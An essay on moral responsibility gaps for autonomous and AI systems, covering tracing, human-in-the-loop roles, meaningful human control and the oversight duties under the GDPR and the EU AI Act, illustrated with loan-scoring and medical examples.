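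*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* describes a scientist who replaces a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job, and the person still feels pain. If that is possible, we cannot rule out that future machines could feel pain. But feeling pain would not be enough to make a machine responsible, since dogs feel pain and we do not hold them responsible for knocking over a vase. Sparrow's premise still seems true of the systems that lenders and hospitals use now, so any blame must fall on people.

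### Blame for taking the risk

The most common objection to Matthias is that somebody controlled the risk even if nobody controlled the act. The people who sent the vehicle to Mars knew it might drive into a hole, though they did not know it would drive into that one.

Matthias partly concedes this. In a note about his learning lift, he says that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts if the manual does not properly warn of the dangers. He calls this "a different point" and adds that there may have been no safer system to choose. But for his critics it is the main point. If the manual does warn of the dangers, the buyer also knows about them and chooses to install the lift.

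*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* compares users of autonomous machines to a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver could not control the car at that moment but knew that a seizure was possible and chose to drive. The owner of a self-driving car likewise cannot predict when or where it might hit someone, but the kinds of accident a car can have are familiar, so any owner should have thought about them.

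Both sides of this dispute use the example of child soldiers. Sparrow argues that children make their own choices without being fully responsible for them, and that their commanders do not control them, so nobody is responsible for the civilians they kill. The 2025 chapter argues that the officer who armed the child is responsible, because the officer knew that control would be lost. The chapter is more persuasive here, because giving up control is part of what the officer did wrong. But the example makes it look easier than it is to assign responsibility for the deaths, since arming a child is wrong even if no civilian dies.

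Knowing about a risk is not enough to make someone blameworthy. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke point out that careful travellers know they might be mugged, yet are not responsible if it happens. Goetze discusses a closer comparison, Bernard Williams's truck driver, who is sober, alert and well trained but kills a child who runs into the road. The driver knew that driving sometimes kills people, but he is not to blame.

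The driver with epilepsy seems blameworthy because the risk was too high. If a doctor had cleared that driver after years without a seizure, we would probably judge the case much as we judge the truck driver's. The chapter therefore goes too far in saying that people who take risks accept responsibility for them. Its argument justifies blaming people who take unreasonable risks with learning machines, but not everyone who uses one.

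Johannes Himmelreich, writing in 2019, also rejects the assumption that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons do harm. He thinks being in command can make a superior responsible. A commander who can keep a weapon on the ground controls whether it kills anyone, though not whom it kills.

Sætra (2021), in *Confounding Complexity of Machine Action*, denies that unpredictability excuses designers at all. He says that even the moves of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, were unpredictable only because human minds are limited. He also warns that accepting this excuse would give designers a motive to make their machines less predictable and to take more risks with them. This is a good reason for the law to refuse the excuse, but it does not show that a careful designer deserves blame, because a rule can have good effects and still be unfair to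 some of the people it covers.

### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

Philosophers have a general account of how people can be to blame for things they could not control at the time. Fischer and Tognazzini (2009), in *The Truth about Tracing*, give the example of Dan, who gets drunk at a party, drives home and runs over a pedestrian he is too impaired to avoid. Dan is still responsible, because blame for the accident traces back to his getting drunk. He had control over whether to do that and should have known what might follow.

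Manuel Vargas argues that this account fails in many cases where we want to use it. He imagines Jeff, who at fifteen decides to behave like a jerk because he thinks it will attract girls. It works, and the behaviour becomes part of his character. Years later, as a middle manager, he cruelly lays off some long-serving employees, and by then he can't help acting this way. We blame Jeff, but a fifteen-year-old could not have foreseen those layoffs. Vargas thinks we must therefore revise or abandon either tracing or the requirement of foresight, or admit that people are responsible much less often than we suppose.

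Fischer and Tognazzini reply that it depends on how precisely Jeff had to foresee the outcome. At fifteen he could not have foreseen that he would lay off those people on that day, but he could have foreseen that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat some people badly. They think this is enough, just as Dan need not have foreseen which pedestrian he would hit. They also doubt that Jeff has really lost control, since we normally expect even jerks to restrain themselves. Timpe's *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility* (2011) also argues that the problem is much less serious once we look more closely at what a person must know to be responsible.

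Tiffany's *Transferred Culpability and the Problem of Voluntary Intoxication* rejects tracing altogether. It defends the legal principle that a guilty state of mind must exist at the time of the act, and argues that an earlier fault cannot supply it. On this view, Dan is to blame for getting drunk, but that blame does not transfer to the death he caused. Two equally reckless developers would then seem to deserve equal blame for releasing their models, even if only one model hurt anybody.

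### The careful developer and the careless one

Suppose two developers each released the small loan network, which makes a short stay at an address count seven times as much for applicants with heavier debts. One developer tested it on many kinds of applicant, told the lender how often it was wrong, and still missed this pattern. The other checked only its overall accuracy before selling it.

Both developers could foresee that the network would wrongly refuse some people, though not this particular applicant, so both had the broad kind of foresight that Fischer and Tognazzini require. But selling a lender a barely tested model is culpable, while selling a well-tested one may not be, so only the careless developer has an earlier fault to which we can trace the blame.

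If the missing tests would not have found the pattern, the developer's carelessness made no difference to the applicant, as when a drunk driver hits someone whom a sober driver would also have hit. The developer still deserves blame for selling an untested model, but is much less clearly to blame for this refusal. An investigator can often find out whether the tests would have found the pattern by running them on the stored model, which is a better use of the stored weights than searching them for someone to blame.

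Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, uses a similar case to challenge anyone who believes in gaps. An engineer sends out an autonomous vehicle without trying to identify its risks, and it injures bystanders. She is plainly to blame, even though she could not predict what it would do. So a gap can arise only when nobody was careless or malicious. Königs asks for an example of conduct that would be blameworthy if an ordinary machine did the damage but is blameless because the machine was autonomous, and he has not found one.

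Careful developers are not to blame for every failure of their systems, but this does not seem peculiar to AI, because the same is true of careful builders of ordinary things. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) discusses an argument by Simpson and Müller that compares AI to bridges. Bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. We accept this if the risk is as low as engineers can make it and nobody bears an unfair share of it.

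Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes what is in dispute. Engineers know roughly what reasonable care requires for a bridge, but there may be no comparable standard for a system whose behaviour results from training and the work of several companies. This is probably the best remaining case for a gap. If nobody has established how much testing is enough, a developer can test less than turns out to be necessary without clearly neglecting anything. Even so, selling the system before anyone had worked out a standard may itself have been reckless.

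### Those who deny the gap and those who welcome it

If only careless or malicious people deserve blame, some harms will be nobody's fault. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp argue in *The risks of autonomous machines* that a harm is either blameless or the indirect fault of designers, manufacturers, regulators or others behind the machine, and they do not regard the blameless harms as responsibility gaps. They worry instead about a "control gap", where a machine's behaviour is riskier than is morally acceptable.

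Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke object that an employee who makes fewer mistakes than average is no less to blame when he does something wrong. That is true, but the employee is a person who did wrong. When a well-made machine fails, there may be no such person, and the two sides disagree about whether there is.

Tigard denies the gap because he thinks responsibility is more flexible than Matthias assumes. As Sætra describes his view, responsibility includes seeing an act as someone's own, holding someone to account, and asking for reasons. If nobody had enough control to deserve resentment, we can still demand an explanation from the developer and insist on changes to the system. Critics say this approach underestimates how badly AI may disrupt those practices. Demanding an explanation, for example, achieves little if nobody can give one.

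Königs also asks why gaps would matter if they existed. One worry is that people will take less care if they know nobody can justly blame them, punish them or make them pay. But a gap arises only when people have taken care, so it wouldn't protect careless people. Sparrow worries about respect for the dead. Königs replies that an army can obey the rules on sparing civilians, avoiding disproportionate harm and using the least harmful means, whether or not anyone is responsible for its weapons' mistakes. It can also show respect by building memorials and, above all, by killing fewer people.

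He is convincing about incentives but less so about respect. Sparrow says that a grieving family is entitled to know why their son died and who thought that risking his life was acceptable. A memorial provides neither answer.

Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that the idea of a harmless responsibility gap makes no sense, because a gap by definition means that something that ought to be there is missing. This dispute is partly about words, since Königs had already noted that if the definition requires that someone ought to be responsible, his conclusion is that there are no gaps.

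John Danaher goes further and argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs somebody. A hospital with one ventilator and two patients who need it will fail one of them. Whoever decides may feel guilty for years, and others may punish them for a choice that had no right answer. Danaher suggests that delegating some of these choices to machines could spare people that burden. The argument does not extend to ordinary errors, such as refusing a loan to someone who would have repaid it, because those decisions had a right answer. An organisation might also describe a choice as tragic when it could have avoided the choice, for example by buying another ventilator.

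Recent work examines the concept of a responsibility gap itself. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the concept defective and proposes replacing it with two, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". *Responsibility gaps and technology* argues that the disagreement comes from how we think about responsibility, especially the role of reactions such as resentment, and not from any advanced technology. The impossibility theorem that Tibebu and Shemtaga published in 2026 revives Matthias's conclusion, but it also supports this view, because its most doubtful condition is about responsibility and foresight in general, not about AI.

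### Four gaps instead of one

The dispute so far has mostly been about blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that AI can create four responsibility gaps, and that closing one may leave the others open.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | An automated car has an avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to one another | A doctor cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis that came from an AI system |
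| Public accountability | Public bodies' ability to justify their decisions to citizens | Private contractors cannot or will not explain errors in a state's system for allocating welfare benefits |
| Active responsibility | The awareness, ability or will to prevent harm | A technology manager sincerely believes that it is not her job to limit her product's effects on users' privacy |

The welfare example comes from Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, about systems in several US states. It shows that a public accountability gap can arise without machine learning if a contract keeps the software's workings private. Software also moves discretion from front-line officials to programmers and data analysts whom citizens never meet.

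Königs's argument concerns only culpability. A court could find that the developer of a diagnostic system was negligent, and the doctor would still be unable to give the patient reasons for the diagnosis. Conversely, a careful developer might be able to explain exactly what went wrong with a system and not be to blame for it.

A gap in active responsibility arises before any harm occurs. The manager in the table may feel no guilt when her product exposes people's private lives, but someone in her position ought to know that she has a duty to prevent this. She probably deserves blame, so her case involves no culpability gap. But blaming her afterwards does not make up for the lack of someone who would have acted in time.

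Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that some culpability gaps are unavoidable and tolerable. They call Matthias and Sparrow "fatalists" for treating the problem as new and intractable, and they think Simpson and Müller are wrong to dismiss it. They also doubt that explainable AI or new liability rules alone would be enough. An explanation is of little use in an organisation where nobody has the time or standing to ask for it.

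### Taking responsibility without fault

Goetze argues that even when a harm is nobody's fault, somebody may still have a duty to take responsibility for it. If a child angrily pours hot gravy over a cousin, we expect the parents to apologise, check for burns and help clean up, even though they may have done nothing wrong. We would think badly of them if they only scolded the child, as a stranger might.

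Goetze explains this through "moral entanglement", which arises when it is unclear where one person's agency ends and another's begins. Parents, for example, shape a child who also acts independently, and developers are in a similar position. They choose the training data and the system's objective, and they judge when training is complete, so their intentions shape its behaviour even when they could not have predicted what it did. They are also usually in the best position to fix it. They should therefore apologise, offer compensation where they can, explain what happened and change the system, even if they do not deserve blame.

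This describes well what a decent developer would do, and it gives victims much of what they want. It is harder to say how much each person owes. For Goetze, the duty is stronger when the connection is more central to someone's identity, so a parent owes more for a child's wrongdoing than a citizen owes for their country's. In a large company, a devoted engineer could then owe more than an indifferent colleague who did the same work. The account may also give everyone a weak reason to apologise without obliging anyone to pay compensation. Strict legal liability would at least settle who pays, though Goetze rejects it as an answer to the moral question.

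Other philosophers want someone to accept responsibility in advance. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke describe two such proposals. Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a person of high rank, such as a general, could willingly sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility for whatever a machine does as one of the burdens of the office. In Taddeo and Blanchard's "moral gambit", people who know that a machine may go wrong and use it anyway accept responsibility for the result.

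Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke call the blank cheque a form of scapegoating, and note that the owner of a self-driving car gets no high office in return for accepting blame. They argue that a machine has no right to act freely, because it cannot respect other people's rights or answer for violating them. It can act only on a right that its user lends it. The user is therefore responsible from the start for what it does, and no responsibility gap can arise.

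They hope this will make users more careful and indirectly push companies to build safer machines. But it also blames the person who may know least about the system. A passenger who buys a well-reviewed car, maintains it and follows every instruction has done nothing that deserves resentment if the car hits someone. Lending the car a right to act may be a good reason to make the passenger pay, or to require insurance, but it does not make the passenger culpable.

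### What follows for appointing an overseer

Matthias rejects what he calls the "trivial solution", in which a human expert checks every output and takes responsibility for it. He gives the example of a lung cancer detector for rural areas that have no pathologist, and says that if every machine could have an expert beside it, nobody would need the machine. He also thinks supervision is impossible when a machine has more information than its operator or works too fast to follow, as with software that controls sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building. An overseer appointed in such cases would have no more control than the operator, and blaming the overseer would be the injustice Matthias wants to avoid.

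His reply doesn't cover every machine. Lenders and hospitals often use models where experts are available, to save time or to catch what an expert might miss. An overseer in those settings could have real control over an individual decision.

Sparrow accepts that requiring a human to approve each use of lethal force would solve his problem in the short to medium term. He doubts that this would last, because combat is getting faster, an enemy can jam the link between a weapon and its overseer, and an army whose weapons wait for approval will tend to lose to one whose weapons do not. He also describes fighter pilots who act on a display where software has labelled each aircraft as friend or enemy. The pilot makes the final decision, but if the label is wrong, it is not obvious that the pilot is to blame.

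If blame belongs to whoever took an unreasonable risk, as the critics of the gap argue, then appointing an overseer leaves the developer who skipped the tests and the manager who bought the system anyway as culpable as before. The overseer might also be at fault, but only for what they could have noticed and stopped. Königs would presumably see no need for an overseer whose only function is to fill a gap, and would ask whether having one prevents harm.

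Danaher's argument gives a reason not to appoint a human overseer for some tragic choices, because asking a nurse to approve the machine's choice between two patients would put the burden of choosing back on a person. Elsewhere, Danaher has warned of a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone but nobody deserves it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that this can encourage people to look for a scapegoat, and an overseer named on the decision would be an easy one to find.

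Goetze's view suggests a more modest role, in which an overseer apologises, explains and arranges repairs without pretending to have caused the harm. This role could narrow the two accountability gaps if the overseer has access to the developer's evidence and the authority to reverse a decision. It does not justify resenting the overseer, and the developers still have their own duty to make amends.

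An overseer can also be to blame because of an earlier choice. Suppose someone takes a job approving loan refusals, finds they have only ten seconds per case, and keeps signing without telling anyone. When a bad refusal gets through, ten seconds may have been too short to catch it, but the overseer could have spoken up months before. The manager who set the ten-second limit had more control than the overseer and could foresee the same result.

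## What a human in the loop is meant to supply

The phrase "human in the loop" comes from engineering and originally had nothing to do with blame. The loop is a feedback loop, in which a device measures the result of its last action and uses the measurement to correct the next one. A thermostat does this without a person, but a pilot who watches the altimeter and adjusts the controls is part of the loop.

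Engineers who simulate such systems can represent the pilot with equations or seat a real one in the simulator. They call a simulation with a real person in it "human-in-the-loop". A 1998 glossary from the US Department of Defense defines the term as a model that requires human interaction. The Federal Aviation Administration has used these simulations to test new automation, with air traffic controllers directing simulated flights. The controllers take part so that engineers can see how the design works with real people, so a controller's mistake probably helps the engineers and doesn't call for punishment.

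Machine-learning researchers later borrowed the phrase for people who help to build a model, for example by labelling training examples. OpenAI relies on hundreds of contractors to grade its models' answers. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) cites a news report that several of them lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. Labellers and graders influence what the model does in general but have no say in any particular output. A lender could therefore truthfully claim to have humans in the loop even if nobody ever reviewed a loan refusal.

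The sense that matters for accountability became prominent in the debate over autonomous weapons. In 2012 Human Rights Watch classified weapons by whether a person must start each attack, can only call one off, or plays no part. A soldier who watches a missile defence system fire by itself, and can stop it, is on the loop. The same classification works for other decisions, so a loan officer who must sign each refusal before it takes effect is in the loop.

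MIDAS, a fraud-detection system used by Michigan's unemployment agency, left people out of the loop. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes how the system flagged people for fraud and sent them questionnaires, often to mailboxes that nobody checked. If they didn't answer, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong. Where a person had reviewed the case, 44% were wrong, which is still a terrible result. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, so the gap does not measure how much the reviewers helped.

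Whether someone is in the loop can depend on where we draw it. Modern lifts have no operators, so nobody is in the loop that moves the lift up and down. But if the loop includes choosing a floor, every passenger is in it. Crootof and her co-authors, American law professors, define a human in the loop as an individual involved in one particular decision made with an algorithm. This definition doesn't require the person's involvement to be useful. They chose it because lawmakers tend to think this way, but they call it misleading because it leaves out the people who design the system, select its data and set its thresholds.

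### Nine roles

Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons lawmakers might want a person involved in an automated decision. They don't claim the list is complete, and one person can fill several roles at once.

| Role | What the person is there to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting errors | Improve the decision | A doctor adjusts a risk estimate that assumes a blood transfusion, because the patient would refuse one |
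| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | A pilot takes the controls when the autopilot puts the plane into a dive |
| Justifying | Give reasons that people can accept or contest | An official explains why a prisoner did not get parole |
| Dignity | Treat the person affected as a person | A judge hears a defendant before passing sentence |
| Accountability | Be liable or open to censure | A doctor answers for a treatment that software only recommended |
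| Standing in | Show that somebody has done something about the risks | An employee ticks a box marked "human review" |
| Friction | Slow the system down | A trader must approve each trade that an algorithm proposes |
| Keeping jobs | Protect the person's own employment | A driver stays in a truck that can drive itself |
| Interface | Help other people use the system | A clerk types in an applicant's details and explains the result |

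A person placed for one of these roles may be useless for another. A loan officer who can reverse any decision can correct a wrong refusal, but an officer who sees only a score can't give the applicant reasons for it. A colleague who understands how the system reached the refusal can explain it, but can't correct it without the authority to change the decision.

Some roles conflict. A pilot who has to rescue a diving plane must be quick, whereas someone placed in the loop to add friction does the job by being slow. A driver kept in a truck to protect a job may make the truck less safe. Crootof and colleagues point out that professions often defend their jobs by saying they catch the machine's errors. That may be true, but it can hide the option of requiring a better machine.

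Even within a single role, there are different reasons for wanting a human. Some people think a human decision-maker shows respect simply by being human. Others think the person's involvement matters only if they do something a machine would not, such as listening to the applicant or considering unusual circumstances. The second view is more convincing because an official who signs a refusal without reading the file shows the applicant no more respect than a computer would.

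A study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman found that people regarded legal decisions as less legitimate when AI played a larger part in them, although the source of the data mattered far more. An organisation might therefore make a decision look more legitimate by putting a person's name on it, even if that person's justification for it were a guess.

"Keep a human in the loop" is therefore a poor instruction by itself. In *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, Li and Zhao (2026) similarly criticize rules that send "complex cases" to a person without defining what makes a case complex. They want the rule to specify what the person must find out or judge. For instance, a lender could send a loan officer every applicant on whom equally accurate models disagree, and ask the officer to establish whether the applicant's income is secure.

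### Power, information, judgment and time

Crootof and colleagues think a person in the accountability role might legitimately be responsible if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. They contrast this with what M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", someone who absorbs the blame for a decision without any real ability to affect it. If absorbing the blame also shields the system and the people behind it, the person is in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver.

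Suppose a lender uses the small loan network and requires an officer to approve every refusal. The network gives an applicant a 0.475 probability of repaying, just below the cut-off of 0.5, so her file goes to the officer.

The officer has power if they can overturn a refusal and grant the loan. The lender's rules may allow this, but its incentives can take much of that power away. A default on a loan the officer granted will appear in the officer's record, while a bad refusal they let stand will probably go unnoticed.

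Many US states require doctors to consult an algorithm before prescribing controlled drugs such as opioids. Appriss, which makes the algorithm, insists that its NarxCare score does not replace a doctor's diagnosis. But a doctor who prescribes to a patient with a high-risk score may face prosecution, so doctors have little power in practice to overrule the score.

The officer also needs more information than the score, which shows that the case was close but not whether the network was wrong about this applicant. To judge that, the officer would need her application, some idea of how often the network is wrong about people like her, and perhaps the fact that two more years at her address would have changed the result. The officer would not need to see the network's weights.

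Judgment is the ability to use that information. An experienced officer might realise that the applicant's short stay at her address is a poor warning sign because she moved four years ago to take a secure job, while a new recruit with the same file might miss this.

Time is easier to measure. If the lender refuses 1,200 applications a day and has one officer working eight hours, the officer has 24 seconds for each, which is hardly enough to open the file. Twenty officers would have eight minutes for each case, which might be enough to read a short file and make a telephone call.

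These conditions restate the traditional requirements for blame in a form that an employer can check. Power and time give the officer control, and information and judgment give the officer knowledge. Responsibility requires all four, because even an expert with full authority and a complete file can do nothing with it in 24 seconds. The conditions also come in degrees, and Crootof and colleagues do not say how much of each is enough.

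Even an officer who has all four is responsible only for letting this refusal stand, not for the manager's choice of cut-off or the developer's testing.

### Finding someone responsible or appointing someone

A rule that requires a human in the loop can help investigators find a person who is already responsible for a decision, or it can appoint a person to take the consequences. Much writing on the subject does not distinguish between these functions. For example, *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) says that including humans "ensures appropriate chains of responsibility are maintained or established", but only maintaining a chain requires that somebody was already responsible.

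Whether someone is responsible depends on what they controlled and knew, not on their job title. If the lender's credit manager saw the test results and set the cut-off at 0.5, the manager is responsible for that choice even if no document names them. Requiring the lender to record the manager's name saves investigators some work, but it doesn't create the responsibility. Someone wrongly named can defend themselves by showing that they had no part in the choice.

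Appointing someone needs another kind of justification, because the person may have had no control over what went wrong. A loan guarantor, for example, promises to repay the loan if the borrower does not. If the borrower defaults, making the guarantor pay can be fair even though the guarantor did nothing wrong, because the guarantor knew what the promise involved and was free to refuse.

An overseer could accept a role on similar terms. The lender would first have to tell them how often the model is wrong and how many decisions they would be answering for. The overseer should be able to turn the job down without losing their livelihood, and the pay should reflect the risk. They should also have enough authority to reduce the risk, including by stopping use of the model. Company directors accept burdens like this in exchange for high pay and considerable power, but a clerk who is simply told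 that their name will now appear on every refusal has not been offered such terms.

An overseer's knowing acceptance can make it fair to demand explanations or money from them, but it cannot make them deserve blame for something they could neither foresee nor prevent, just as it would be absurd to resent a guarantor for the borrower's default. The law makes a similar distinction. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) points out that criminal responsibility, unlike some forms of civil liability, usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Holding an overseer criminally responsible without these would be unfair, and courts might well refuse to do it.

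Appointing an individual to pay compensation may also be pointless, because the lender could compensate many wrongly refused applicants and a junior employee could not. A better reason to appoint an individual is that someone who expects to be held responsible for a system will watch it more carefully, though this works only if they can act on what they see.

The two kinds of rule can agree, because an appointment can change the facts. If the lender gives an officer real authority, good information, training and enough time, the officer gains control over decisions. When a bad refusal gets through, investigators may then find that the officer really was responsible for it. An officer who is appointed only to sign becomes a liability sponge.

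Leaving the role undefined is also risky. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a study of drone swarms for disaster response, Longo (2026) warns that blame tends to fall on the operator nearest the system when organisations have not said explicitly who is accountable for what. An organisation that appoints nobody may therefore make a scapegoat of someone who never agreed to the role.

### Meaningful human control

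In the debate over autonomous weapons, many campaigners and governments came to demand "meaningful human control", not just a human in the loop. A person can be in the loop while, in the words of Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". But policymakers and engineers had no detailed account of what would make control meaningful.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their account on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of responsibility. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. The process need not be entirely inside their heads. Someone who decides an important matter by tossing a coin has knowingly adopted that method, so they are still responsible for the decision.

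Applied to machines, the theory yields two necessary conditions. Under the first, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call tracking, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the reasons or facts were different, its behaviour would change to match.

A well-known image classifier shows how a system can fail this test while giving correct answers. It separated photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. The loan network may have a similar fault. The lender has a reason to refuse people who are unlikely to repay, and a short stay at an address is sometimes a sign of that. If the network also marks down people who have moved to take secure jobs, it is responding to the short stay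 and not to the lender's reason.

The other condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may justifiably blame them, or react to them in other ways, because of those effects.

This person need not be the one at the controls. Some critics of autonomous weapons, including Peter Asaro, insist that an operator decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda replies that a commander can keep enough control by following proper targeting procedures, such as NATO's, before launching the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can work at a distance, but doubt that commanders currently understand such weapons well enough. At the lender, the person who satisfies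 the condition might be the credit manager who tested the network and can withdraw it, even if an officer signs the refusals.

It matters that one person has both kinds of understanding. Suppose the network's developers know it is unreliable for people who have recently moved, but assume that lending decisions are the lender's business. The credit manager accepts responsibility for those decisions, but lacks training and so believes the network is much more reliable than it is. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar split between programmers and military commanders, and conclude that it creates a responsibility gap.

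Their example seems to require more than their definition does. Under the definition, someone need only be in a position to understand their responsibility, but the programmers in the example fail because they do not feel responsible. The definition is better on this point, because if people had to feel responsible before they could be responsible, a developer could escape responsibility by never thinking about it.

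On this account, anyone who is going to work with an automated system also has a duty to check beforehand whether it will let them do what they ought to do, or to have someone else check. Designers have a matching duty to make that check possible. A loan officer could ask how many refusals arrive each day and whether anyone has ever reversed one. If the lender conceals the answers, much of the responsibility for what follows moves from the officer to the lender.

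Meaningful control does not guarantee good decisions. A lender that deliberately uses a discriminatory model may have complete control over it, which makes the lender more blameworthy. The account also does not settle whose reasons the model should follow when the lender wants profit, applicants want fair treatment and regulators want few defaults. Other writers use the phrase differently. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, a review of the idea in health care, found no consistent set of conditions for such control, although tracing appeared in 17 of the works it covered and tracking in 12.

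The idea that control can work at a distance helps to answer Matthias's objection that no pathologist can check a cancer detector built for places without one. The objection is a strong one against relying on an overseer to correct the machine's diagnoses, because a nurse at a rural clinic may have the power and time to correct them but lacks the judgment to recognise a cancer cell.

The nurse can still fill other roles, such as explaining to a patient what happens next, or stopping the machine when it plainly breaks down. Responsibility for wrong diagnoses would then lie with other people, perhaps those in the health ministry who tested the detector and chose to send it there. Matthias comes close to this view when he notes that society as a whole decides to use such a risky technology because it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks. But a named official at the ministry, unlike society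 as a whole, could answer a patient's questions.

### What Article 22 of the GDPR requires

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

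These rights mainly serve dignity and the correction of errors. Crootof and colleagues cite Lee Bygrave's view that European law in this area reflects a fear of reducing people to their "data shadow". The rights improve accuracy less than a check on every case would, because the person who intervenes sees only contested decisions. Justification depends more on the separate right to an explanation, which the Austrian phone customer CK used against Dun & Bradstreet.

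The word "solely" also gives companies a reason to appoint a token reviewer. If a person signs every refusal, the company can say that the decision was not solely automated. Kaminski has argued elsewhere that the person's involvement must be meaningful for that claim to hold. Reuben Binns and Michael Veale identified another loophole, which is that Article 22 applies only to the last step. One company's software might in effect settle the matter with a score before an employee of another company formally makes the decision.

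That was OQ's situation in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), where the German court had found that banks almost always refused consumer loans to applicants with poor scores. The ruling counts the score itself as an automated decision when the lender draws strongly on it, so having a loan officer who nearly always follows the score no longer keeps the scoring company outside Article 22.

The ruling makes the stand-in role much less useful to companies, but it can be hard to tell whether a lender draws strongly on a score. It would be unclear, for example, if the lender's officers approved a fifth of the applicants with poor scores. The scoring company's duties would then depend on how another firm's employees behaved, which the scoring company might have no way of knowing.

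### What the AI Act requires, and when

The EU's AI Act, published in 2024, describes the overseer in more detail. It classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk and divides the duties between the developer, which it calls the provider, and the deployer.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its outputs, disregard or reverse them, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

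The two articles cover most of what Crootof and colleagues ask for. Authority corresponds to power, competence and training correspond to judgment, and the duty to make the system understandable corresponds to information. Neither article specifies how much time an overseer must have for each case. A lender might argue that a trained officer with full authority and 24 seconds per refusal satisfies both articles, though a regulator could reply that such oversight isn't effective.

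Article 26 also fixes a problem that Crootof and colleagues criticised in the 2021 draft, which only told deployers to follow the provider's instructions, so nobody had to train the overseer or give them authority. They also objected that dividing the duties left nobody responsible for how the person and the machine worked together, and the final Act keeps that division. McClune complains that the Act still doesn't say who the overseer should be. In many companies, the overseer is someone who already worked there, or a former employee rehired as a contractor to supervise the software that replaced them.

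The stated purpose of Article 14 is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The overseer's role is mostly to correct errors, including biased ones, though the power to stop the system also adds resilience. For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it, which also adds friction. Neither article requires the overseer to meet the applicant, listen to her or give her reasons.

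These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for credit assessment and many other uses, but an EU amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, as National Law Review reports. The postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and both articles are in those sections.

*Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit assessment. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The European Parliament's research service also expects the Act to take full effect in 2028 (*AI Act*, 2025, updated October 2026).

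Until then, a refused applicant can rely on Article 22 of the GDPR but not on the AI Act's rules about overseers. Companies already have a more general duty under the Act to support "AI literacy", a basic understanding of AI, among the staff who operate their systems.

When the oversight duties start, they and the fines for neglecting them will fall on the provider and the deployer. The Act requires a lender to appoint an overseer to prevent harm, but it does not make the loan officer who fills that role liable for bad refusals he or she fails to stop. Whether the officer can be sued, disciplined or dismissed over one will depend on national law and the officer's contract.

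## Whether overseers control the decisions they are blamed for

A loan officer with the power, information, judgment and time to stop a bad refusal may still not notice that it is bad. Psychologists first studied this problem in aviation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 study by Skitka and colleagues in which flight crews followed automated recommendations that they would not have made themselves, and checked other instruments less when the automation was present. This tendency, called automation bias, affects how much blame an overseer deserves, because missing an error is weak evidence of carelessness if most competent people would have missed it too.

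### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Experience only partly protects overseers from being misled by a wrong suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

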